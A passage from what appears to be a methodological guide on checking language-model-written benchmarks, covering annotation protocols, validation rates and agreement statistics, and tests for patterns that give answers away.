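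People can also rewrite faulty items. An early example was WANLI, a natural language inference dataset that Alisa Liu and colleagues published in 2022. GPT-3 drafted sentence pairs, and crowdworkers could revise a pair before they labelled it. For IcelandicQA, GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 questions and answers from Icelandic Wikipedia, and people verified and corrected them.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, the 2026 audit that also examined MultiWikiQA, gives some idea of what this work achieves. Three of its researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks as valid, flawed, or severely flawed. IcelandicQA came out much better than MultiWikiQA, which a model had also written from Wikipedia but nobody had corrected. Unverified machine translations of English tests varied widely:

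| Unverified translation | Items sampled | Share judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 250 | None |
| MMLU | 28 | Under 10% |
| ARC (school science), EuroEval's version | 112 | 20% |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | 112 | 55% |

The comparison supports human correction, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference came from the correction. Different models wrote IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA, so GPT-4o's drafts may have been better even before correction. The auditors also knew which benchmarks were machine-made and acknowledge that this may have biased them. Their labels combined factual mistakes with bad Icelandic, even though a test-taker may still answer a badly worded question correctly.

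In FactoryBench, an independent solver answered 20 items without seeing the stored answers and matched 19 of them. The team annotated the one mismatch. The paper calls this check "the closest thing to an independent human attempt", so the solver may not have been a person. FactoryBench also differs from benchmarks written by language models, because experts wrote its question templates and software computed most of its answer keys from labelled recordings.

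The result applies to a small, carefully vetted part of FactoryBench, which has 69,691 items in full. The 20 items came from a set of 102 that an expert had already worked through, and the team admitted an item with a repaired fault only after a blind re-check. Even for items this well vetted, 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate below 90%. For each of the 102, the team recorded the expert's answer, a written derivation and the code that produces it. These records are more useful to other builders than the result, because a reader who doubts an answer key can follow the reasoning and run the code.

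### When annotators use language models

Blind answering loses much of its value if the annotator pastes the item into a chatbot. The builders then compare one model's answer with another's, and the two may share the same mistake. If the annotator uses G, the item is checked only by the model that wrote it.

The Icelandic audit found signs of something similar in Belebele, a reading test in many languages. Belebele's creators said that expert translators had worked without machine translation. But in one Icelandic item, whose options should all be countries or other political entities, the correct answer was given as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird, instead of the word for Turkey. The auditors concluded that the translators had used machine translation at least to some extent, since no fluent speaker would make this mistake. The example shows that annotators may break a stated rule, but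 not how often they do.

FactoryBench's expert could use ordinary analysis software but could not ask a language model to produce, check or revise an answer. This rule is easier to enforce with a few supervised people than with anonymous crowdworkers. Builders can also plant items that people answer correctly and popular chatbots get wrong, then investigate annotators who repeatedly give the chatbots' answer. Such items will be hard to find for simple belief stories, because current models mostly answer questions about them correctly, so supervised sessions are safer. Asking annotators for written reasons helps less than it used to, because a chatbot can write those too.

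### A protocol for the belief benchmark

The builders recruit fluent adult readers who had no part in writing the specification or the prompts. Three of them check each of the 1,000 items. Stories that differ only in whether Ilse sees the passport being moved go to different readers, because someone who read both versions would notice what the builders had changed. The builders also mix in 50 items with deliberate faults. In some, the character should have noticed the move, and in others two options are defensible. The share of these faults that readers catch indicates how many similar ones they miss elsewhere.

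| Step | Who | What they see | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three annotators, working separately | Story and question | An answer in their own words, or "cannot tell" |
| 2 | The same three | The options, in random order | Their choice, or "none of these", and the sentence in the story that supports it |
| 3 | The same three | The same screen | Whether a careful reader could defend each other option, and how |
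| 4 | The same three | A short rubric | Whether the question is about a belief, and whether the story makes clear what the character saw or heard |
| 5 | The same three | The key | Whether they accept it, with a reason either way |
| 6 | A reviewer who knows the specification but did not write the prompts | The item without its key, then the annotators' answers and reasons, then the key | The reviewer's own answer, then a decision to keep, revise or remove the item, and the type of fault |
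| 7 | Three new annotators | Each revised item | Everything in steps 1 to 5 |

Once an annotator completes a step, the software locks it, so nobody can change an answer after seeing the key. The software also records who answered, how long each step took and which version of the item they saw. Annotators never see G's explanation of the key, the intended difficulty or any test-taker's results.

An item goes to the reviewer if any annotator chooses an answer other than the key, defends a second option, marks a problem on the rubric or rejects the key. The reviewer also receives 50 randomly chosen items that nobody flagged, in case all three annotators missed the same problem. A revised item counts as new, because the revision may have introduced a fault.

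The $4,200 estimated earlier for three answers per item would pay for little more than step 2, so the full protocol will cost considerably more. If money is short, the builders should publish fewer items and keep all the steps. The released benchmark should include the annotators' answers from steps 1 and 2, which the key could not have influenced.

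## Reading validation rates and agreement figures

After the human check, builders usually publish a validation rate and a figure for how often the annotators agreed. Both are easy to misread. A benchmark with a 94% validation rate can have 15 flawed items in 1,000 or more than 80, depending on how carefully the annotators worked. Annotators who agree on 92% of items can have an agreement coefficient of only 0.16.

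### What a validation rate estimates

A validation rate estimates the share of items the annotators would accept if they checked the whole set in the same way. It equals the share of sound items only if the annotators make no mistakes or their mistakes cancel out. It also applies only to the set the sample came from. CARTE's 88.8% was for drafts. The team then removed the ones its volunteers had rejected, so the published items should be better than that figure suggests.

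Suppose annotators check a random sample of 200 of the belief benchmark's 1,000 items and accept 188. The validation rate is 94%, and the error rate is 6%. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports the same median sample size and error rate among papers that gave an error rate, which were only 18% of those with human annotation.

Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the builders should publish a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, has these limits:

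[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share accepted, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals made this way contain the true share about 95% of the time. With p = 0.94 and n = 200, the interval runs from 89.8% to 96.5%. If the annotators judged every item correctly, the benchmark probably contains between 35 and 102 flawed items.

The simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) would give 90.7% to 97.3%, which is slightly too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested it on simulated model scores, which raise the same statistical problem. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails if the annotators accept all 200 items, because both limits are then 100%. The Wilson interval would still extend down to 98.1%, which allows for 19 flawed items.

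Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer exact intervals, which are usually a little too wide but never too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues consider the extra width a fault. The choice hardly matters here, since the exact interval runs from about 90% to 97%. Klie and colleagues also point out that nobody checks the same item twice. A sample of 200 covers a fifth of the benchmark, so the real uncertainty is about a tenth smaller than the Wilson formula implies.

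The builders would have to check about 680 of the 1,000 items to know the rate more precisely, to within one percentage point. If they only need to decide whether a batch of drafts is good enough, they can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. They choose a sample size and the largest number of flaws they will tolerate, and reject the whole batch if the sample contains more.

Suppose a team wants to avoid accepting a batch of 1,000 items if 50 are flawed. They could check a random sample of 58 and reject the batch if they find any flaw. The sample would miss all 50 flawed items about 5% of the time, but the same rule would reject a batch with only 20 flawed items about 70% of the time. Better plans use a larger sample and allow a few flaws. Klie and colleagues found that this method, called acceptance sampling, could need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate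 with a confidence interval that has the same statistical guarantees.

All these methods assume that flaws occur independently. If several items share one story, a mistake in the story can spoil all of them, so the builders should sample whole stories.

### Why high agreement can give a low kappa

Two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they read carelessly. Chance-corrected coefficients try to allow for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

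κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but decided independently. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when Pₒ equals Pₑ.

Suppose two annotators check all 1,000 belief items. Each accepts 95% of them, and they agree on 92%. Only one set of counts fits those figures:

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
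|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| First rejects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Two reviewers might each accept 95% of the items and agree on 92% of them. If they decided independently, they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and both reject 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

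Kappa is low here because flaws are rare. If each annotator had accepted half the items, Pₑ would have been 0.5, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. When nearly every item is acceptable, the annotators are almost certain to agree on most of them, so kappa depends on whether they reject the same ones. Each of these two annotators rejects 50 items, but they have only 10 of those in common. They disagree on 80 items, and one of them must be wrong about each.

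Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect in kappa. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) recounts the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that Pₑ treats every rating as if it were random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike.

Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, assumes that annotators guess on only some items, as if by tossing a coin. It replaces Pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average acceptance rate. PABAK sets Pₑ to 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle more than two annotators and missing answers, is almost the same as kappa in this example. The last column below shows what each measure would be if the annotators still accepted 95% of items but chose which ones to reject independently of each other.

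| Measure | Baseline | These annotators | Independent annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.92 | 0.905 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.905 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.905 | 0.16 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.095 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

AC1 is nearly the same for these annotators as for two people whose rejections are unrelated. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives a more extreme case. Two raters who each accept 90% of cases must agree on at least 80% of them. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke explain that AC1's baseline is really the expected rate of disagreement, so for a given level of agreement, AC1 rises as flaws become rarer, while kappa falls. They also warn against applying kappa's verbal labels, such as "substantial", to AC1, because AC1 is usually higher.

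Experimental evidence is more favourable to AC1. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people compare the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much of the agreement was due to guessing. They grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 rating pairs each. Raw agreement was the best predictor of true reliability, explaining 84% of the variation between sessions, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa. On average, raw agreement overestimated true reliability by 13 points, while kappa underestimated it by more than 31.

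That result may not apply to benchmark checking, because a benchmark's builders need to know whether annotators find the flawed items. Zhao and colleagues counted agreement on correct judgements as reliable, whichever category the judgements fell in, so two annotators who accepted all 950 sound items and missed all 50 flawed ones would be rated very reliable.

The four counts in the first table are more useful for that purpose than any single coefficient. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) recommends choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one other coefficient. Otherwise a builder could calculate several coefficients and publish the most flattering one.

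Kappa also depends on the number of joint rejections. In a sample of 200 with the same proportions, both annotators would reject only two items. With the same acceptance rates, kappa would rise to 0.26 if they both rejected three items and fall to 0.05 if they both rejected one.

Agreement on blind answers is easier to interpret because annotators choose among four options. Suppose each letter is the key equally often, and each annotator picks the key on 95% of sound items and a random wrong option on the rest. They will agree on about 90% of the items, slightly less than in the example above, but kappa will be about 0.87 because independent choices would match only a quarter of the time. Such a result shows that readers understand the items the same way, but it doesn't prove that the keys are right, since two people who misread a story the same way also agree.

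### Flaws that reviewers miss

A confidence interval accounts for chance differences between samples, but not for reviewers who approve flawed items or reject sound ones. Suppose a model writes 1,000 items and 20% are flawed. Reviewers catch 70% of the flawed items and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones.

| Drafts | Written | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Flawed | 200 | 60 | 140 |
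| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |

Reviewers approve 820 of the 1,000 drafts, a validation rate of 82%. This is close to the true share of sound drafts, 80%, only because their mistakes nearly cancel out, with 60 flawed drafts approved and 40 sound ones rejected. The builders discard the 180 rejected drafts and can truthfully state that people approved every published item, but 60 of the 820 published items, or about 7.3%, are still flawed.

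If the builders know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the validation rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a 1978 correction by Rogan and Gladen to models that grade answers. The algebra is the same for people who check items:

share sound = (validation rate + share of flaws caught − 1) / (share of flaws caught + share of sound items accepted − 1)

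For the drafts above, this gives (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80, the correct share.

The correction can considerably change what a validation rate implies. With these reviewers, the 94% from the earlier sample would imply that 98.5% of the items were sound, leaving about 15 flawed items in 1,000. The reviewers would reject 5% of the items even in a perfect benchmark, so most of the 6% they rejected here must be sound. If they never rejected a sound item but still missed 30% of the flaws, the same 94% would imply about 86 flawed items in 1,000.

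The 50 deliberately faulty items in the protocol can be used to estimate the share of flaws that reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 35, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. With that uncertainty alone, the flawed share of the 820 published items could be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. The planted faults may also be easier to spot than G's own mistakes, in which case more flaws remain than calculated.

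Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different flaws. If three reviewers each catch 70% of the flaws, and their misses are independent, together they will miss fewer than 3%. But if they miss the other 30% because of misreadings that nearly everyone shares, three reviewers will catch only a few more flaws than one would.

### What the remaining flaws do to scores

At that flaw rate, about 73 of the 1,000 items in the belief benchmark would be flawed. The best score that a perfect test-taker could expect depends on what is wrong with them:

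| Fault in the 73 items | Best expected score |
|---|---|
| The key marks a wrong option | 92.7% |
| Two options are equally defensible | About 96% |
| The wording is clumsy but the answer is clear | 100% |

Suppose all 73 keys are wrong, and two strong models answer 98% and 95% of the 927 sound items correctly. Their published scores would be about 91% and 88%. The gap between them shrinks only slightly, from 3 points to 2.8, but the ratio of their mistakes changes much more. The first model makes about 19 real mistakes and the second about 46, a ratio of 2.5. Counting mistakes from the published scores gives 92 and 119, a ratio of only 1.3. Someone choosing a model for work where every mistake matters could easily conclude that the two are similar.

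The ranking can also be wrong. If the weaker model shared enough of G's errors to choose the option marked correct on 40% of the faulty items, it would score slightly higher than the stronger model. If the 73 items instead had two equally defensible options, and each model chose between them at random, the scores of two equally good models would typically differ by about half a point because of those items alone.

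Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured how many apparent model errors come from bad questions. They gave several leading models questions from 15 well-known benchmarks, usually a sample of a few hundred from each. They then read every question that at least one model got wrong according to the key, corrected errors in the key, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They called the results platinum benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score should be possible.

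For 14 of the benchmarks, they compared the number of model errors before and after this work. In eight of them, bad items had caused more than half of the apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so bad items had caused 48% of the errors. Bad items had caused only 5% of the errors on high-school maths questions from MMLU, and none on two of the three logic tests, whose questions were generated by programs.

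These benchmarks were not written by language models, so the percentages don't show how common bad items are in model-written tests. The study may also have missed some bad items, because the researchers did not read questions on which every model matched the answer key. The study tested models from January 2025 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer real mistakes, so bad items would probably cause a larger share of their errors on the same uncorrected tests.

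The last few errors on a benchmark can still reflect real weaknesses in a model rather than noise. Nearly every model continued to make mistakes on the corrected tests, and following these up revealed some consistent failures. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

Flawed problems matter less when even the best model's score is far below the share of problems that are valid. Three experts checked 300 of the 1,859 programming problems in *CreativeBench*, which GPT-4.1 helped write, and judged 89.1% valid. The experts could see the reference solutions, which may have anchored their judgments and raised that figure. But the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60% of the problems in each of the benchmark's two parts. If a model solves 55% and fails every flawed problem, the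 flaws account for 10.9 of the 45 points it loses, or about a quarter, and the rest of its failures are on valid problems.

The same flaws will matter more as models improve. If a model solved 85% of the problems, the flaws would account for 10.9 of the 15 points it lost, or almost three quarters. They may already affect small differences in scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53.8% of the problems in one part of the benchmark and 48.2% in the other, and flawed problems could cause a gap of that size if they were concentrated in one part.

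### Removing items on which annotators disagree

Builders can raise a validation rate by publishing only the items on which every annotator agreed. This removes many flawed items, but also sound items that people find hard. In the experiment with bars, every comparison had a right answer, but Zhao and colleagues found that raw agreement fell from 84% on the easiest comparisons to 52% on the hardest.

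Suppose the belief benchmark has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, all sound. Each annotator chooses the key on 98% of the easy items and 75% of the hard ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the builders keep only the items on which all three annotators match the key, about 753 easy items and 84 hard ones remain, so the share of hard items falls from 20% to 10%.

Two models that both answer 99% of the easy items correctly, but 80% and 70% of the hard ones, would score about 95% and 93% on the full set and about 97% and 96% on the reduced set. The gap halves even though the builders have removed no flawed items. Keeping the items that models fail makes the set harder instead, but it also raises the share of flawed items.

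The protocol sends disputed items to a reviewer, along with the annotators' written reasons, because disagreement is a good reason to look at an item again. The item should stay if the reasons show that one annotator overlooked a sentence, but the builders should revise or remove it if they show that careful readers can defend two answers. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* adds that some questions are subjective and have no single right answer. An example in a belief benchmark would be whether Ilse should forgive Tomas. Such an item needs a different scoring method, no matter how many annotators agree on the answer.

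The builders should publish the number of items they removed at this stage and mark the disputed items they kept. Anyone can then calculate scores with and without the disputed items. If a model does much worse on those, the next step is to reread them, because hard questions and bad ones would both produce that result.

### What no validation rate shows

Suppose every story in the belief benchmark ended with a sentence such as "Ilse did not see Tomas move the passport, so she still thinks it is in the desk drawer." Annotators could reasonably accept all 1,000 items, for a validation rate of 100%, because the answer keys would be right, no other option would be defensible, and every question would be about a belief. But a test-taker could copy each answer from the story's last sentence without working out what the character knows, so the benchmark would test reading rather than reasoning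 about beliefs.

A high validation rate also does not measure difficulty, since every item could be sound and still so easy that all the leading models answer it correctly. Asking annotators to rate difficulty would not solve this, because different items may be hard for people and for models.

Builders could catch the copied answers by adding a rule to the rubric, since the fault is visible in a single item. To find a shortcut across many items, such as the correct answer usually being the first place named in the story, they would have to analyse the items together.

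## Finding patterns that give the answer away

Software can find patterns that give the answer away across many items by counting which words and other features occur with the correct answer. Benchmark builders can also hide part of every item and see whether a model still finds the answer. Both methods cost much less than human checking, but their results are easy to misread.

### Habits of machine writers

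A language model asked to write thousands of items tends to reuse a few ways of writing them. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) measured this by having GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B recreate part of the Stanford inference corpus. The models received the same photo captions and almost the same instructions as the original crowdworkers, and wrote a true, a possible and a false hypothesis for each caption. The training set built from each model's output had 133,629 caption-hypothesis pairs.

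For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote the false hypothesis "Two women are swimming in a pool." The item is sound, since nobody can do both at once. But GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in the training set it wrote, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times too. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each writer by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers', so a validation rate would have favoured GPT-4.

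They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets and 72% on the human-written one. Guessing would score about 33%. Because the captions and instructions were the same, most of the difference probably comes from the writers. The generators date from 2023. Nobody filtered their output, so the figures describe raw drafts, not a finished benchmark.

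To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated this for each word w and label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The result is the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. They kept words with a share of at least 0.8 and ranked them by frequency, because a rare word gives away the answer to few items. The table shows the top word for each label, with its share and frequency.

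| Writer | True | Possible | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Humans (95%, 128) | tall (85%, 418) | sleeping (84%, 1,747) |
| GPT-4 | person (85%, 11,764) | to (85%, 7,087) | swimming (92%, 16,281) |
| Llama 2 | person (81%, 22,264) | Someone (100%, 4,092) | celebrity (92%, 2,359) |
| Mistral 7B | There (99%, 16,707) | be (97%, 5,154) | The (81%, 38,491) |

Human writers also used give-away words, but far less often. A simple classifier that looked for only ten words scored above 60% on every machine-written set, but on the human-written set it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

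Some of the words probably came from the prompt. "Someone" appears in its example of a possible hypothesis, and "There" opens its example of a true one. Builders can reduce this by changing the examples from batch to batch. Using several generators may help less than they hope, because different writers share some habits. A classifier trained on the crowdworkers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the crowdworkers' own.

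The same count works for the belief benchmark, using options instead of hypotheses. Suppose "where she left it" appears in 120 options and 90 of those are keys. With four options per item, chance would produce about 30, so the phrase gives the answer away. Rare words need more caution. If a word appears in only five options, each from a different item, all five will be keys by luck about once in 1,000 times. If the benchmark has 2,000 such words, about two of them will look like perfect clues by chance.

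An option's length or format can also reveal that it is the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors. One biology question asks which structures bacteria lack. The correct answer lists six structures, while each of the nine distractors lists three. In a physics question, the nine distractors end in "J/K" and the correct answer is "0" with no unit.

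In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that wrong answers tend to be longer in HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. They trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, including its length and its use of negation and hedging. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, was 0.973 on HaluEval, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

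On MedHallu, a medical test with model-written wrong answers, patterns in the answers gave an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.710 for length alone. Checking only length would have missed part of the problem. Flawed items can also spread between benchmarks. For example, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval.

### Hiding part of the item

Counting finds only the features that someone thought to count. A partial-input test is more general. It gives a model only part of each item, such as the options without the question. If the model does better than chance, something in that part helps predict the correct answer.

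What to hide depends on the skill. A test with only the options could not reveal that the key is always the first place named in the story, because the model has to see the story to know which place came first. The belief benchmark needs at least three versions:

| What the model sees | Expected score if the items are clean | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 25% | The wording, length or position of the options gives away the key |
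| Question and options | 25% | The key is often the most usual place for the object |
| Everything except the sentences that show whether the character saw the move | At most 50% | The order of places, or another detail of the story, gives away the key |

The 50% limit in the last row comes from the paired stories. Once those sentences are removed, the two stories in a pair should be identical, but their correct answers still differ. A model that gives the same answer to both can get at most one right. If a model scores well above 50% over the whole benchmark, the stories must differ in some way the builders did not intend.

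### Running the test by prompting

The simplest way to run a partial-input test is to prompt an existing model. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) told models that they would see only the options and should use "any strategy necessary" to choose. With a more standard prompt, some models abstained more often, which lowered their scores and made the benchmark seem to have fewer giveaway patterns than it did.

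With 1,000 independent items and four options, a model that guesses will usually score between 22% and 28%. A model can score above that range just by favoring one letter, if that letter is correct often enough. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on multiple-choice items from a Ukrainian exam for judges without showing them the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a set of 8,128 items, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the items.

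Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating what a model's preference for certain positions would earn on its own:

habit score = q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D

Here q is the share of the model's answers at each position, and g is the share of correct answers at that position. Llama's habit score was 28.7%, so the content of the options added only half a point.

A more thorough method is to show the model every item four times, with the key in each position once. A model that ignores the content will average exactly 25%, whichever positions it prefers. On 400 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the key first and 65.0% with the key last, which shows a strong preference for the last option. Its average was about 36%, so it was also using some of the content.

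### Running the test by training

The second way is to train a classifier on partial items and their answer keys, then test it on items it was not trained on. The training items can come from a separate set made by the same generator, but most benchmarks don't have one. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends cross-validation instead. For the belief benchmark, the builders would divide the 1,000 items into five groups, train the classifier on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat until every item had been tested once.

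Related items must stay in the same group. Namjoo and colleagues kept the right and wrong answers to each question together, and the belief benchmark's builders should do the same with all versions of a story. Otherwise the classifier could recognise a story from its training data, and its score would no longer measure how well a pattern carries over to new stories. The builders can also shuffle the keys and train again. If the score stays above chance, there is a mistake in the procedure.

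Training a model to answer from the options alone usually gives higher accuracy than prompting it to do so. On MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues got 23% by prompting the small model Qwen3-4B and 41% after training it. Training helps because the model learns the habits of the benchmark's writer, in addition to using its existing knowledge of tests and the world.

Prompting a model without training it can therefore make a vulnerable benchmark look safe. Brown and colleagues gave a text-only model the questions and options from tests meant to require looking at images. Without training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions came from templates, but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose builders had already removed questions that models could answer without the images.

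The higher figure is also more worrying, because the model being tested can learn the same habits without seeing the benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 without them, so better use of the videos may explain very little of the improvement. A model trained on other stories by G might improve on the belief benchmark in the same way.

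Builders still need both tests. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, training did not help Brown and colleagues' model, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It probably relied on prior knowledge of the subjects.

A low score from one classifier is weak evidence that a benchmark has no patterns that give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues tried the older model DeBERTa on MMLU-Pro and it learned nothing, although Qwen3-4B had reached 41% on the same options. A trained classifier's score is therefore a minimum estimate of how often these patterns reveal the answer, because a better classifier may find more.

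### Do machine-written options leak more?

Chandak and colleagues ran the trained test on several popular benchmarks, always with the options alone:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the options | Score from options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mostly people, for exams | 39% (chance 25%) |
| *YourBench*'s replication of MMLU | A language model | 61% |
| MMLU-Pro | People, with added distractors from GPT-4 Turbo | 41% (chance 10%) |
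| SuperGPQA | Experts working with language models | 34% (chance 10%) |

The classifier scored similarly on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, although a guess is much less likely to be right with MMLU-Pro's ten options than with MMLU's four. It covered about 19% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MMLU, 34% on MMLU-Pro and 27% on SuperGPQA. Chandak and colleagues conclude that using language models to write options seems to make the problem of shortcuts worse.

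The comparisons fit that conclusion, but the writer is not the only difference in any of them. The replication of MMLU has different questions, drawn from different documents. SuperGPQA covers different subjects, and experts helped make it. The training data also varied, because the researchers used a benchmark's own training set if it had one and half of the test set otherwise.

Another problem with MMLU-Pro is that people wrote the original options, including the key, while a model wrote many of the distractors. A classifier could do well by learning to tell human writing from machine writing, even if the model's distractors were no worse than a person's. Having one writer produce all the options would remove that clue, but not every clue. A single model wrote everything in the *YourBench* replication, and the classifier still scored 61%.

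Ovcharov ran a cleaner experiment on 113 of the Ukrainian exam questions, keeping the questions and keys and replacing only the distractors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new distractors, and a second model checked that they were wrong. Given only the options, Sonnet chose the key on 38.1% of the new versions and 27.4% of the originals. With so few items, the difference could be chance. It could also reflect Sonnet recognising its own writing, since it both wrote the distractors and took the test.

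Proebsting and Poliak's experiment is therefore the best evidence that machine writing leaves stronger artefacts, although it covers only sentence pairs and older generators. Options written by people can also give the answer away. GPT-5.6 chose the correct option on 51.5% of 8,128 human-written exam items without seeing the questions, even though Ovcharov had already removed the items that a weaker model could answer that way.

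### Shortcut or skill?

A model that picks the correct answer without seeing the question may not be using an artefact. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test with mostly four options. The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models produced while answering ARC items.

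One item had the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", and it chose trees. In other cases the models recalled facts or ruled out options that were false regardless of the question. But some explanations relied on shallow clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

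When a model guessed the missing question and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% of the time on ARC and 13% on MMLU. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a model that guesses the wrong question will usually give the wrong answer. But the high match rates show that the model had inferred the question correctly in many of its successes. Balepur and colleagues argue that inferring and answering a hidden question takes skill, so success without the question is not always a flaw.

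The evidence depends on whether the explanations reflect how the models chose. GPT-5 predicted a model's choice from its explanation more than 90% of the time, and the explanations mentioned clues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options. These checks show that the explanations were consistent with the choices, but a model could still write a plausible reason for a choice it made some other way. It might also have memorized the item from its training data. No guessed question matched the original word for word, but the researchers could not rule out memorization.

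Chandak and colleagues' objection to multiple choice applies whichever strategy a model uses. They argue that multiple choice measures how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, while users need it to produce right answers. If a classifier can tell them apart without seeing the question, a high score is weak evidence that a model can produce right answers. They propose removing the options and having another model compare each free-form answer with the reference answer.

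Which side is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. In a science test, knowing that trees are renewable is part of the skill, so an item that a model solves by guessing the question may still be useful. That defence fails for the belief benchmark, because a model can't know what Ilse saw without reading the story. It might easily guess from the four places that the question is where someone thinks an object is, but if it also regularly picks the correct place, something in the item is giving the answer away.

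A very simple classifier can help separate the two explanations because it cannot infer a missing question. Using only their six features, Namjoo and colleagues identified the correct answer with 68.9% accuracy in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions (guessing would give 50%). Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 83% on the same version, but some of the extra accuracy may come from factual knowledge.

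In the simpler result, the most useful feature was the number of negations, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. Questions about misconceptions often have "no" as the correct answer, so the pattern partly reflects the subject. The pattern is still a problem for the test, because a model that simply chose negative answers more often would appear more truthful.

### Whether models use the shortcut

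Chandak and colleagues accept that a pattern in the options doesn't prove that a test-taker relies on it when the whole item is visible. If a model can easily work out where Ilse thinks her passport is, it can answer without relying on which option is longest.

Builders can test whether a model relies on a clue by changing the clue and leaving the rest of the item alone. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) describes a way to do this for the length of the answer options. In a question about the capital of France, "Paris" becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine." Another version lengthens a wrong option, "Berlin", instead. The added words don't help to answer the question, so a model that relies on knowledge should do equally well on both versions.

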